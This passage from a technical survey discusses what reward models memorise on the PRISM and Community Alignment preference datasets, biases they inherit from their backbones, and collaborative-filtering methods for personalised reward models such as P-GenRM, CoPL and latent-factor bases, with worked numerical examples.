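Verhoeven and colleagues looked for comparisons that a reward model gets right only after training on them. For each comparison in PRISM and Community Alignment, they took the average probability that reward models gave to the rater's actual choice when the comparison was in their training data, then subtracted the average for models trained without it. They call the difference counterfactual memorisation. A value near zero can mean that the models do well either way or badly either way, so the researchers also analysed each average separately.

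The averages come from the 25 training runs, each of which left out all data from about a fifth of the raters. The researchers used Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters, as the backbone and trained only added parameters, about 2 per cent of the total. They made three passes over the data, but held-out accuracy was highest after the first, then fell from 65 to 63 per cent on PRISM and from 72 to 69 per cent on Community Alignment. They overtrained on purpose to bring out memorisation, so a reward model that sees its data once probably memorises less.

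The reward models predicted most comparisons well even without training on them, so these comparisons needed little memorisation. To find out how the others differed, the researchers used software to measure 84 features of every response, including its length, its emotional tone and whether it complied with the request. They added the datasets' information about raters and responses. They then trained a small neural network to predict the reward models' performance on each comparison from the differences between the chosen and rejected responses.

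On PRISM, these features explained 56 per cent of the variation in performance on training comparisons, 52 per cent of the variation in performance on held-out comparisons, and 39 per cent of the variation in memorisation. The corresponding figures for Community Alignment were 63, 38 and 33 per cent. Each held-out result is averaged over only five models, so some of the unexplained variation is noise.

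The table shows the average Shapley value for each group of features. This measures how far the group moves the network's prediction, up or down, from its overall average.

| Feature group | PRISM, in training | PRISM, held out | Community Alignment, in training | Community Alignment, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which language model wrote the response | 0.47 | 0.44 | – | – |
| Rater's margin | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
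| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Compliance, refusal and similar behaviour | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Rater's background | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.50 |

### Which language model wrote the response

In PRISM, the strongest influence was which of the 21 language models had written each response. (In Community Alignment, one model wrote every response.) The reward models were not told which model wrote a response, so they must have learned to detect this from the text. Their rankings of the language models closely matched the raters' rankings, with rank correlations above 0.8. When a rater rejected a response from a generally popular model, the reward models' predictions were much worse if the comparison had been held out, but only moderately worse if they had trained on it.

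Verhoeven and colleagues regard this as memorising an artefact of how the dataset was built. That seems slightly harsh, since popular models presumably write better answers on the whole, which makes their style a rough guide to quality. But recognising a model's style is useless in RLHF, where a single language model writes all the responses that the reward model scores. The PRISM reward models did worse when the same model had written both responses, especially on training comparisons.

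*CHARM* (2025) describes a related bias in five widely used reward models. It compares the scores they gave language models with those models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between the answers of different language models. Language models with higher ratings mostly got higher scores, but some scored well above what their ratings justified. All the overvalued models had gone through preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons or on a reward model's scores. That training may have given their writing traits that reward models overrate.

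### Clear-cut choices

Reward models did better on the PRISM comparisons they had trained on when the rater had placed the two responses further apart on the slider. On held-out comparisons, this distance made little difference except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues call this misallocated memorisation, arguing that a good reward model would handle obvious cases by general rules and memorise only the difficult ones.

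At least part of the pattern has other explanations. On PRISM, the training loss included the rater's margin, following a method from Llama 2 that is meant to help with clear-cut pairs. The definition of memorisation also counts added confidence. If training raises a model's margin on a comparison from 1 to 3, the probability it assigns to the rater's choice rises from 0.73 to 0.95. That adds 0.22 to the memorisation score, even though the model already had the order right.

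Community Alignment has no slider for preference strength, so the researchers estimated the margin from how raters split on shared prompts. This measures how much raters agree rather than how strongly any of them prefers a response. A pooled model can't fit both sides of a split, so any such model should perform better on wide-margin comparisons, whether or not it wastes its capacity.

### Length and compliance

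Length influences held-out comparisons more than training ones, whereas the rater's margin does the opposite. By default, the reward models predict that the longer, more complex response will win. They do well on unseen comparisons when it does and badly when it doesn't, and they have to memorise the exceptions. Verhoeven and colleagues call this overgeneralisation.

They found the same thing without choosing the features in advance. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks representations down into a few recognisable features, on the differences between chosen and rejected responses. In PRISM, memorisation was highest for comparisons where the rater had picked a brief answer, sometimes a single word. The comparisons that models predicted well whether or not they had trained on them had long, neutral answers that did what the prompt asked. Opinionated answers on divisive political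 subjects, where the better response depends on who is judging, fell in between. The features in Community Alignment were harder to tell apart, probably because all its responses come from one model.

Much as with length, the models generalise easily to comparisons in which the rater preferred the response that complied with the request, and must memorise those in which the rater preferred a refusal. Adopting the user's framing without question, a form of sycophancy, does not fit this pattern. The models did worse on held-out comparisons in which only the chosen response did this, which suggests that they rewarded it too little. These results don't explain how reward models might lead chatbots to flatter users.

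Length may carry over so readily because the two responses in a comparison nearly always differ in length. They do so in 98 per cent of PRISM comparisons, while in fewer than 2 per cent does one response refuse outright and the other not. Training therefore adjusts the weight on length about sixty times as often as the weight on refusal. What the model has learned about length elsewhere can offset a preference for brevity in a particular situation.

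The evidence on length is less clear than the table suggests. When the researchers used each group of features alone, length and complexity explained almost none of the variation in held-out performance on PRISM. The rater's margin explained 30 per cent, although its Shapley value there is much smaller. These figures are hard to reconcile with the Shapley values, and Verhoeven and colleagues warn that their results are associations rather than causes. Editing a response gives more direct evidence, because one can change its surface, keep its content and see whether the score changes. *DynaCF* (2026) uses simple rules to alter a response's surface cues while preserving its main content, and trains the reward model on the altered copies as well.

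### How a rater's traits can enter through the prompt

In Community Alignment, the rater's background most influenced held-out performance, mostly because of raters with at most a secondary education. They made up about 14 per cent of the raters in the data used and supplied 22 per cent of the comparisons. The reward models did worse on their choices than on other raters' choices, and much worse when their choices were held out of training.

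A pooled model can infer a rater's traits only from the text. The prompt can change how much a response's features affect its score, but it can't favour either response by itself, because anything it adds to both scores cancels in the margin. Suppose that people who type without capitals or punctuation tend to pick short answers. The reward model could learn to score short answers higher after prompts typed that way. It would then predict a new rater with the same habit better than a model that ignored the prompt's style, because it would be using similarity between raters, even without their names.

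Verhoeven and colleagues attribute the education group's results to the models memorising a group trait, but they found no difference between this group and other raters in English proficiency or in the subjects they discussed. The second recruitment wave could also explain the results. It supplied roughly nine in ten of the group and almost no other raters, because Zhang and colleagues ran it to reach less educated people.

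The results on held-out raters also suggest that the models memorised the choices of particular people rather than a trait shared by the education group. Each run held out only a fifth of the raters, so about four-fifths of the group normally stayed in training. If the models had learned what the group had in common, they should have done well on its held-out members, but they did poorly. They would also do poorly if the members' choices were hard to predict for any reason, including carelessness.

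On PRISM, where the researchers had 77 items of information about each rater instead of 28, background had little influence. Prompts can in principle reveal a rater's traits, but this finding is weak evidence that a pooled model gains much from those traits.

### Preferences stated in the prompt

Users sometimes state in the prompt what kind of response they want. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether reward models can use this information. Language models wrote four responses to each of 1,097 questions and tasks from existing test sets, in styles that differed clearly in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Each response then got a new prompt, worded so that it was the only suitable response of the four. In one prompt based on a question about the meaning of "armed robbery", the user asks for a precise legal definition, which suits a formal, terse response.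 In another based on the same question, the user asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop, which suits a casual, wordy one.

This design does not reward preferences that ignore the prompt. A model that always prefers the longest answer will rank the four responses in the same order for every prompt. Its best-of-N accuracy, the share of prompts for which it ranks the right response top, will be 25 per cent, because its top-ranked response is right for only one prompt in four. Its accuracy on pairs will be 50 per cent. To score higher, a model must change its ranking according to the prompt.

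Zhou and Li tested 24 model configurations with 7 to 685 billion parameters. A 235-billion-parameter language model, prompted to rank the four responses, had the highest best-of-N accuracy, at 49.27 per cent. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an ordinary reward model with a score head, reached 49.16 per cent and got 70 per cent of pairs right. The researchers also reworded each prompt twice. The Skywork model ranked all four responses in the same order under all three wordings 58 per cent of the time, compared with only 16 per cent for the 235-billion-parameter model.

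Reward models can adapt to a preference stated in the prompt, but they often fail to. The best model scored lowest on mathematics and code, where its best-of-N accuracy was 42 per cent, compared with 56 per cent on chat. Zhou and Li had checked that the mathematics and code answers were correct, so the answers differed only in style, which can't vary much in a proof.

The results don't directly measure differences between raters, because no raters took part. Language models wrote the prompts and responses, other language models checked them, and people inspected a random 20 per cent. Human readers might disagree with some of the official answers, so the highest realistic score may be below 100 per cent. Even with a perfect score, a pooled model could not distinguish between two people who type the same words. It can respond only to the tastes people state in their prompts, and they rarely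 state them all.

### Preferences inherited from the backbone

A reward model's scores also depend partly on the language model it is built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* by having reward models score one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Earlier work had compared two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama version to variants of "Freedom".

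To see whether this was a general pattern, Christian and colleagues tested ten leading reward models on 54 versions of the question, using word lists that psychologists had compiled for agency (such as "success" and "skills") and communion (such as "friends" and "relationships"). Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized. The original Llama and Gemma language models showed the same split in the probabilities they gave these words, before any reward training.

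The ten models came from several developers, so differences in data might partly explain the results. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical data and settings. On a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed early in training, then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. In runs on different amounts of data, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons. A third backbone, Qwen, leaned even further towards communion than Gemma, and its gap with the others remained after 100,000 comparisons.

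One pair of existing reward models still showed a large gap after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. But their developers used a method that preserves the backbone's ability to generate text, and the method may also have preserved the backbone's biases.

This is probably because few raters ever choose between an answer that praises love and one that praises freedom. Training therefore does little to determine how the model ranks the two, and the ranking depends largely on the backbone's representations. One-word answers are an unusual test, and the same leaning may have less effect on the score of a paragraph about tax. Still, two reward models trained on the same choices can rank new responses differently.

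### Larger backbones

A billion parameters is small for a reward model, and larger language models both memorise and generalise better. Verhoeven and colleagues therefore checked their PRISM results with the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. To save computation, they trained on each comparison eight times and held it out only twice. The larger model memorised slightly more and did little better on unseen comparisons. The same comparisons tended to be hard for both models, and the feature groups ranked in nearly the same order, with authorship, the rater's margin and length at the top.

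That is good evidence that the 1B results are not a quirk of one small model. But it covers only a threefold increase in model size within one model family, and the researchers do not extend their conclusions to models with more than 10 billion parameters. They also trained only a small set of added parameters, which matters because earlier studies found that models memorise more when all their parameters are trained.

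The evidence for inherited preferences covers a much wider range of model sizes. The ten reward models that Christian and colleagues tested had between 2 and 27 billion parameters. They also compared the underlying chat models, pairing each Llama 3 model from 1 to 70 billion parameters with each Gemma 2 model from 2 to 27 billion. In all 21 pairings, Llama favoured "Freedom" over "Love" relative to Gemma, and the difference generally grew with the size of either model.

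## Predicting a rater's choices from similar raters

A pooled reward model cannot use the fact that Ana and Ben usually agree. Early recommender systems relied almost entirely on such agreement. In *GroupLens*, Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues (1994) built one for Usenet, a network of online discussion boards. Readers scored articles from 1 to 5, and the software predicted how much each reader would like articles they had not yet opened. It did not use the articles' text and relied on the assumption that people who had agreed in the past would probably agree again.

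### The weighted vote

To apply this to comparisons, count a choice of response A as a vote of +1 and a choice of B as −1. Write $v_{i,j}$ for rater $i$'s vote on pair $j$, and $a$ for the target, the rater whose choice is missing. The similarity between the target and rater $i$ is the average product of their votes over the $n$ pairs that both have judged:

$$w(a,i) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} v_{a,j}\,v_{i,j}.$$

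Each product is +1 if the two raters agree and −1 if they don't, so their similarity is the share of shared pairs on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. Two raters who agree on 9 of 12 shared pairs have a similarity of (9 − 3)/12 = 0.5. If they agree on only 3 of the 12, it is −0.5.

The next step is to pick neighbours, usually a fixed number of the most similar raters who have judged the new pair. Their votes then count in proportion to their similarity:

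$$p_{a,j} = \frac{\sum_i w(a,i)\,v_{i,j}}{\sum_i |w(a,i)|}.$$

Suppose three raters have judged the new pair.

| Rater | Similarity to the target | Vote | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | +1 (A) | +1 |
| Second | 0.5 | −1 (B) | −0.5 |
| Third | −0.5 | −1 (B) | +0.5 |

The weighted votes add up to 1 and the absolute weights add up to 2, so dividing the first by the second gives +0.5. The method therefore predicts that the target will pick A, although two of the three raters picked B. The third rater's vote for B counts in favour of A because this rater usually disagrees with the target.

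With scores instead of choices, the formula needs a correction for how people use the scale. Breese, Heckerman and Kadie (2013), in *Empirical Analysis of Predictive Algorithms for Collaborative Filtering*, a comparison that dates from 1998, give the general version:

$$p_{a,j} = \bar v_a + \kappa \sum_i w(a,i)\,(v_{i,j} - \bar v_i).$$

Here $\bar v_i$ is rater $i$'s average score, $\kappa$ makes the absolute weights add up to 1, and $w$ is the correlation between two raters' scores. If one rater only gives scores from 3 to 5, another only gives scores from 1 to 3, and the two are perfectly correlated, a 5 from the first predicts a 3 from the second. PRISM's slider scores would need this correction for each rater's average, but pairwise choices don't, because which response is labelled A is arbitrary.

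Negative weights can lead to wrong predictions. Suppose the third rater disagrees with the target only about politics, and the new pair sets a sensible recipe against gibberish. The third rater picks the recipe, and because of the negative weight, this choice counts toward predicting that the target will pick the gibberish. Resnick and colleagues saw a version of this problem. Two people may agree about technical articles but not about jokes, so they kept a separate table of scores for each discussion board.

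In *Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Recommendation Algorithms* (2001), Sarwar, Karypis and colleagues tested the other neighbourhood method, which looks for similar items. In their experiments, it was faster and gave better predictions than searching for similar people. A reward model uses similarity between representations instead of similarity between items.

### Raters who share no comparisons

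Similarity between raters is harder to replace. The correlation uses only items that both raters have judged, and Breese and colleagues note that it works poorly when they share few. Raters in PRISM share none, and each rater in Community Alignment makes only about seven judgements on shared prompts. If each shared prompt went to ten raters at random, those seven judgements would link a rater to about 63 others, nearly always through a single prompt.

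Two raters who share only one pair and agree on it get a similarity of 1, which is too high for so little evidence. One remedy is to treat every missing vote as 0 and take the cosine, which is the sum of the products of their votes divided by the product of the two vote vectors' lengths. Two raters who made 20 choices each, share two pairs and agree on both then have a similarity of 2/20, or 0.1. This lowers the similarity of raters who share few of their pairs, but raters with no pairs in common still get a similarity of 0, however alike their preferences are.

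So similarity has to be measured by something other than a count of agreements. Survey answers are one possibility, though they may not help much in predicting raters' choices. In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's o3 model to predict choices in a sample of PRISM. It got 62.4 per cent right with no information about the rater and 63.3 per cent with basic demographics. It got 64.0 per cent with a description it had inferred from the rater's past choices, and 64.2 per cent with the rater's own statement of how an AI should behave. These differences are small, and they come from giving the model information about the rater rather than from finding similar raters.

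Other methods compare written descriptions of raters' tastes (P-GenRM), trace chains of shared judgements through a graph (CoPL), or compare the weights that a latent-factor model learns for each rater.

### P-GenRM: neighbours with similar written profiles

P-GenRM is a generative reward model, a language model that writes an assessment and then scores each response. It reads the prompt, the candidate responses and three of the rater's past comparisons, then writes a short account of the rater's preferences, a list of weighted criteria and the scores. The developers trained it first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for scoring the chosen response higher and for covering the rater's stated preferences.

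The account depends on the prompt as well as the rater. When one PRISM rater asked for music, the assessment gave most weight to concrete recommendations. When the same person asked about moral responsibility, it added a criterion for philosophical openness. Raters can therefore be similar on one subject but not on another, much as in GroupLens, which kept separate tables for different subjects.

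To find neighbours, Zhang, Lin and colleagues turned each account into a vector with a text-embedding model and sorted the vectors into 50 clusters. The centre of each cluster became a prototype, $a$. They then adjusted the prototypes so that they would help predict choices. For a prompt with embedding $q$, the model combines the prototype with a summary $g$ of the rater's past comparisons:

$$z = a + \lambda_1 W_1 q + \lambda_2 W_2\, g, \qquad g = \sum_\tau \alpha_\tau o_\tau, \qquad \alpha_\tau = \mathrm{softmax}_\tau\!\left(\frac{o_\tau^\top q + \rho\, o_\tau^\top a}{\sqrt d}\right).$$

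The vector $o_\tau$ encodes a past prompt and the difference between its chosen and rejected responses, and $d$ is the dimension of the vectors. The softmax turns the bracketed numbers into positive weights that sum to 1, with larger weights for past comparisons that resemble the current prompt or the prototype. The constants $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and $\rho$ set the balance between the parts, and the matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned during training.

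The margin is $\Delta = z^\top(y_c - y_r)$, where $y_c$ and $y_r$ are the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses. It has the same form as the margin from a linear head, with $z$ in place of the weights $w$, so a prototype is in effect a first guess at the head weights for a cluster of raters. Training minimises $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, with penalties for moving a prototype far from the centre of its cluster or from its previous position.

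At prediction time, P-GenRM assigns the target to the nearest prototype and picks the $n$ most similar raters. It scores each response $m$ times from the target's own history, then once from the history of each neighbour:

$$s(y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{x=1}^{m} s_x(y) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_{u_i}(y).$$

No neighbour needs to have judged either response, because the model predicts what each would think. This avoids the overlap problem, but it means the neighbours' votes are guesses. Neighbours also count equally, unlike in GroupLens, and together they have as much weight as the target's own history. If the target's history gives average scores of 7 for A and 6 for B, and the neighbours' histories give 5 and 7, the totals are 12 for A and 13 for B, so the predicted choice is B.

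The tests used two sets of comparisons that earlier researchers had filtered for cases where personal taste matters, with 131 raters from Chatbot Arena and 720 from PRISM. These are the accuracies for the version built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1:

| Scorings from the target's own history | Neighbours | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| 8 | 0 | 73.6% | 65.8% |
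| 4 | 4 | 73.7% | 66.2% |
| 16 | 0 | 73.9% | 66.7% |
| 8 | 8 | 74.9% | 67.4% |
| 32 | 0 | 75.6% | 67.7% |
| 16 | 8 | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| 16 | 16 | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| 0 | 8 | 66.9% | 57.7% |

Zhang, Lin and colleagues report a gain of about 3 points from the best setting, with 16 own scorings and eight neighbours. Much of this comes from scoring repeatedly and averaging, which would help even without neighbours. A fair test of neighbours compares rows with the same total number of scorings. Replacing eight of 16 own scorings with eight neighbours adds 1.0 point on Chatbot Arena and 0.8 on PRISM. Replacing four of eight adds 0.1 and 0.4 points respectively. The standard errors are about 1.5 points on Chatbot Arena and 0.7 on PRISM, so these results are compatible with neighbours adding nothing.

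A separate test of the number of prototypes has the same weakness. With eight own scorings and four neighbours, accuracy on Chatbot Arena rises from 72.7 per cent with no prototypes to 74.3 per cent with 50. But the 72.7 per cent figure is identical to the result for a single scoring. Compared with eight own scorings and no neighbours, using 50 prototypes raises accuracy by 0.7 points, while using 25 or 125 lowers it slightly.

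The last two rows of the table are more informative. On PRISM, predictions from the eight neighbours alone are nearly 6 points less accurate than those of an ordinary pooled reward model built on the same Llama model, which scored 63.3 per cent. Going from eight neighbours to 16 lowers accuracy by more than 3 points on both datasets. The neighbours' share of the total stays the same, so the drop probably comes from the extra eight raters, who are less similar to the target. Zhang, Lin and colleagues likewise take the drop as a sign of how personal the task is.

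Neighbours ought to help most when a rater's own history is short. P-GenRM's accuracy on Chatbot Arena was 59.8 per cent with one past comparison, 64.6 with two and 72.7 with three, after which it levelled off. Those runs didn't use neighbours, and the researchers don't report whether adding them would have raised accuracy with one or two comparisons to the level reached with three.

One test did use raters from outside the training data, with questions from the website StackExchange. Six language models answered the questions. Three language models, two of them also among the six, then scored the answers by how well they met each asker's needs. Each reward model had to reproduce the resulting ranking of the six models, given three past interactions per person. P-GenRM with neighbours had an average rank correlation of 0.638, compared with 0.619 for a language model with 235 billion parameters.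 With only six models to rank, the correlation moves in steps of 0.057, so the lead equals one step in one of the three subject areas. The test also did not include P-GenRM without neighbours.

### CoPL: neighbours in a graph

*CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) links raters through chains of judgements. Its graph has a point for every rater and every response, with a positive link from a rater to each response they chose and a negative link to each one they rejected. If Ana and Ben chose the same response, they are two steps apart. If Ben and Cara both chose another response, Cara is four steps from Ana, even if she and Ana have judged none of the same responses. Recommender systems used this idea earlier, and Sarwar and colleagues describe one such method, Horting, which also connects people through intermediaries.

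Each rater $u$ and response $r$ starts with a random vector, $e_u$ or $e_r$. In each round, a rater's vector takes in the vectors of the responses they judged:

$$e_u \leftarrow \psi\Big(W_0 e_u + \sum_{r \in N_u^+} \alpha_{u,r}\big(W_1 e_r + W_2(e_r \odot e_u)\big) + \sum_{r \in N_u^-} \beta_{u,r}\big(W_3 e_r + W_4(e_r \odot e_u)\big)\Big).$$

$N_u^+$ and $N_u^-$ are the responses the rater chose and rejected, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and $\psi$ is a simple non-linear function. The factor $\alpha_{u,r}$ is $1/\sqrt{nm}$, where $n$ is the number of responses the rater chose and $m$ is the number of raters who chose the response. A popular response therefore contributes less to each rater's vector. The factor $\beta_{u,r}$ is calculated the same way from rejections. Each response's vector is updated from its raters' vectors in the same way, so after four rounds a vector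 contains information from up to four steps away.

The score is the dot product $e_u^\top e_r$. Training adjusts the matrices and the starting vectors to minimise the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

These scores exist only for responses in the graph. To score new text, Choi and colleagues trained a second model, built on Google's Gemma, that reads the response itself. It uses the rater's vector to select one of eight small sets of added parameters, and it also uses a set shared by all raters. Raters with similar vectors tend to get the same one of the eight, so Ben's choices train parameters that also determine Ana's scores.

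A new rater $u^*$ has no vector, but CoPL can build one from a few comparisons without further training. It takes raters who chose at least one of the same responses and averages their vectors:

$$e_{u^*} = \sum_u w_u e_u, \qquad w_u \propto \exp(\gamma_u/\kappa), \qquad \gamma_u = \sum_{(y_c,\,y_r)} \log \sigma\big(e_u^\top e_{y_c} - e_u^\top e_{y_r}\big).$$

The sum in $\gamma_u$ runs over the new rater's comparisons, so it measures how well the model's predictions for neighbour $u$ match the new rater's choices. The constant $\kappa$ was 0.07, so small differences in fit produce very large differences in weight. Suppose the new rater has made eight choices. If the model gives each choice a probability of 0.8 for one neighbour and 0.7 for another, the first gets about four million times the weight of the second. The average then depends almost entirely on the best-matching neighbour.

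The tests of CoPL used 10,000 simulated raters, divided equally into two or four groups. Each group judged responses from UltraFeedback by a single quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. In the main tests, each rater judged eight pairs when there were two groups and 16 when there were four, from a pool of 25,993 pairs. The "oracle" below is given every rater's group and all the judgements, and trains a separate reward model for each group. The results are for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma on new pairs.

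| | Two groups | Four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 61.8% | 56.2% |
| CoPL | 63.8% | 62.6% |
| CoPL with a separately learned vector per rater | 62.1% | 56.8% |
| Oracle | 64.5% | 61.5% |

The third row shows how CoPL performs without information from neighbours. This version learns each rater's vector directly instead of passing information over the graph, and is otherwise unchanged. With four groups, it loses nearly all of CoPL's advantage over the pooled model. A rater's sixteen choices were enough to place them only when the model could link those choices to other people's.

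For 100 new raters in the four-group test, CoPL reached 61.6 per cent accuracy. An unweighted average of the neighbours' vectors gave 59.9 per cent, and fitting a vector to the new rater's own 16 choices gave 59.2 per cent. Using neighbours therefore improved accuracy, and weighting them improved it further.

The graph model's predictions were far better than the final model's. When the graph model predicted missing choices for raters and responses already in the graph, it was right 90 per cent of the time with four groups. On new responses, CoPL's accuracy was 62.6 per cent. The oracle did no better, so the main remaining obstacle was recognising from the text which response better matches a rater's preferences, rather than working out what those preferences are. Choi and colleagues suspect that the cause was their use of small language models.

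This is much stronger evidence for using neighbours than P-GenRM provides, but it comes from an extremely favourable setting. Everyone in a group has exactly the same taste and always chooses consistently. Each pair also averages about three raters in the two-group test and six in the four-group test, which keeps the graph connected. In PRISM, no two people judged the same responses, so each rater would be connected only to their own responses and no information could pass between raters. CoPL would need shared prompts like those in Community Alignment, or a way of merging responses with nearly the same meaning.

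### Raters as patterns of judgements in content moderation

Content moderation offers another way to compare people who have judged different things. Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, studied people who had graded social media posts and comments for offensiveness, hate speech and similar qualities. They compared every grade with the probabilities that a language model gave to the possible grades. If $p(y)$ is the probability of the grade $y$ that the rater chose, and there are $K$ possible grades, the mismatch is

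$$\frac{1}{K}\Big[(1-p(y))^2 + \sum_{y' \neq y} p(y')^2\Big].$$

Suppose the model gives the lowest grade on a five-point scale a probability of 0.6 and the others 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. A rater who chooses the lowest grade gets a mismatch of 0.04, and one who chooses the highest gets 0.26. The researchers then described each rater by the three quartiles of their mismatches. These descriptions can be compared even if two raters saw different posts, or if one made 30 judgements and the other 300.

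The "ghost annotator" is a similar description of the language model, based on the cases where it chose a grade that no human had given. The researchers measured its cosine similarity to each rater. They then calculated what share of each demographic group fell in the quarter of raters closest to the model, using the only dataset with enough demographic variety. With ghosts built from the other three datasets, the share was lowest for men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa, at about 21 to 22 per cent, and highest for women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania, at about 28 to 29 per cent.

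Lai and colleagues call the pattern robust because it held for four language models, and suggest that it comes from the models' pretraining data. But the gaps are modest, given that 25 per cent would be average. The shares are also nearly identical in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, perhaps more because everything was reduced to three numbers than because the pattern was confirmed 12 separate times.

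The study doesn't predict anyone's judgements, and its descriptions of raters would be a poor basis for doing so because they record how far a rater departs from the model but not in which direction. If the model rates a post as probably in the middle of the scale, a rater who finds it harmless and one who finds it appalling can get the same mismatch. Two people who disagree about every post could therefore appear to be perfectly similar. A description meant for prediction has to record what each rater prefers, as P-GenRM's written accounts and CoPL's vectors do.

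### Chance agreement and raters without neighbours

Similar raters' choices improve predictions most when each rater has made few choices and raters fall into groups with shared tastes. If one person has made hundreds of comparisons, a model can learn that person's taste directly, and other people's choices add little. Those choices are more useful when the person has made only a handful of comparisons, but a handful is too few to distinguish raters who share the person's taste from those who agreed by chance.

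Two raters who choose at random will agree on all three of their shared pairs one time in eight. In a pool of 1,000 such raters, about 125 would match the target perfectly, but none would help predict the target's other choices. With ten shared pairs, the expected number of chance matches falls to about one. Real raters agree more often than this because some responses are plainly better, and agreeing that an answer is wrong reveals little about taste. Breese and colleagues describe an adjustment that gives less weight to items many people have voted on. For comparisons, the natural equivalent would be to give less weight to pairs on which almost everyone agrees.

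Raters with unusual tastes may have no close neighbours, but a method that uses eight neighbours will still select eight. The weighted vote doesn't show how weak the matches are, because it divides by the total weight. If eight raters each have a similarity of 0.1 to the target and all pick A, the result is +1, the same as if all eight were perfect matches. Sarwar and colleagues warn that when a system sorts people into clusters, predictions can similarly suffer for those near the edge. A lack of close neighbours is more likely in a small pool, and an early trial that led to GroupLens suggested that seven people were too few to get the full benefit.

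Zhang, Lin and colleagues checked whether P-GenRM neglects small groups. Its 50 PRISM clusters contained between 18 and 930 comparisons, and accuracy ranged from 58 to 75 per cent. The average over clusters was 65.2 per cent, almost the same as the average over comparisons, so small clusters did not do noticeably worse. But the overall figure matches P-GenRM's accuracy without neighbours, so the check probably left out the use of neighbours, which is the part of the method most likely to harm unusual raters. The check also can't identify raters who are far from every prototype, because they are still assigned to the nearest cluster.

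P-GenRM gives the eight neighbours a fixed half share of the weight, however poorly they match the rater. A safer design would make their total weight depend on how similar they are in absolute terms, and use the pooled score when none are close.

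## Latent-factor models of rater preferences

A latent-factor method can predict the preferences of raters who are unlike any others, because it learns a few reward directions from everyone's choices and then has to estimate only each rater's weights on those directions.

Park, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Completion*, applied this idea to choices between pairs. They start from a table with a row for each rater, a column for each item and a score in every cell. Nobody observes the scores. The data contain only choices, and rater $u$ picks item $j$ over item $k$ with probability $\sigma(X_{uj} - X_{uk})$, as in the Bradley-Terry model. To fill in the table, they assume that people judge items by a few common features and differ in how much each feature matters to them. Each score is then the product of two short lists, $w_u$ for the rater and $b_j$ for the item:

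$$X_{uj} = w_u^\top b_j.$$

The algorithm alternates between fitting each rater's list to that rater's own choices, with the items' lists fixed, and fitting the items' lists to all the choices, with the raters' lists fixed. If rater $u$ picks $j$ over $k$, the second step moves $b_j$ towards $w_u$ and $b_k$ away from it, which also raises the score of $j$ relative to $k$ for anyone whose list resembles $w_u$.

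Sharing the items' feature lists across raters greatly reduces the number of comparisons each rater needs to make. With $K$ features, $N$ raters and $M$ items, each rater needs to make about $K(1 + M/N)$ comparisons, compared with about $KM$ if the method treated each rater separately. For 5 features, 1,000 raters and 10,000 items, that is 55 comparisons instead of 50,000. Both figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so the real numbers are larger.

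### From a table of items to a basis

This method cannot score a response that is missing from the table. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, point out that no table could cover every possible response, since language models choose among tens of thousands of tokens at every position in the text. They and several other groups therefore compute the response's list from its representation $h$. Let $V$ be a matrix with $K$ columns, the basis, so that the response's list is $V^\top h$. The score for rater $u$ is then

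$$r(x,y,u) = h^\top V w_u.$$

Each column of $V$ works like the linear head of an ordinary reward model and gives the response one basis score. The rater's weights combine the $K$ basis scores into a single score. If the representation has 4,096 entries, a separate head for each rater would have 4,096 weights. A factor model with $K = 5$ has five weights per rater, plus 20,480 that all raters share.

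Suppose a basis has two directions that happen to measure accuracy and length. Response A scores 0.4 higher than response B on accuracy and 1.2 higher on length, a difference of $(0.4, 1.2)$. Ana values accuracy but dislikes long answers, so her weights are $(1, -0.5)$. Chloe likes both, so her weights are $(1, 0.5)$.

| | Margin of A over B | Probability of picking A |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 1.2 = −0.2 | 0.45 |
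| Chloe | 1 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.0 | 0.73 |

If the two raters judge such pairs equally often, a pooled model can do no better than estimate the average probability, 0.59, so it predicts A for both. The factor model predicts B for Ana. Because Ana is nearly indifferent between these two responses, this correction raises the expected accuracy on her choices only from 45 to 55 per cent.

### How the two kinds of similarity multiply

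The update rule for a single linear head contains only the similarity between responses, $h_{\text{new}}^\top(h_c - h_r)$. In a factor model, the update also depends on the raters.

Suppose rater $u$ picks the response with representation $h_c$ over the one with $h_r$. The margin is $m = (h_c - h_r)^\top V w_u$, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the basis is

$$\nabla_V \mathcal{L} = -\sigma(-m)\,(h_c - h_r)\,w_u^\top.$$

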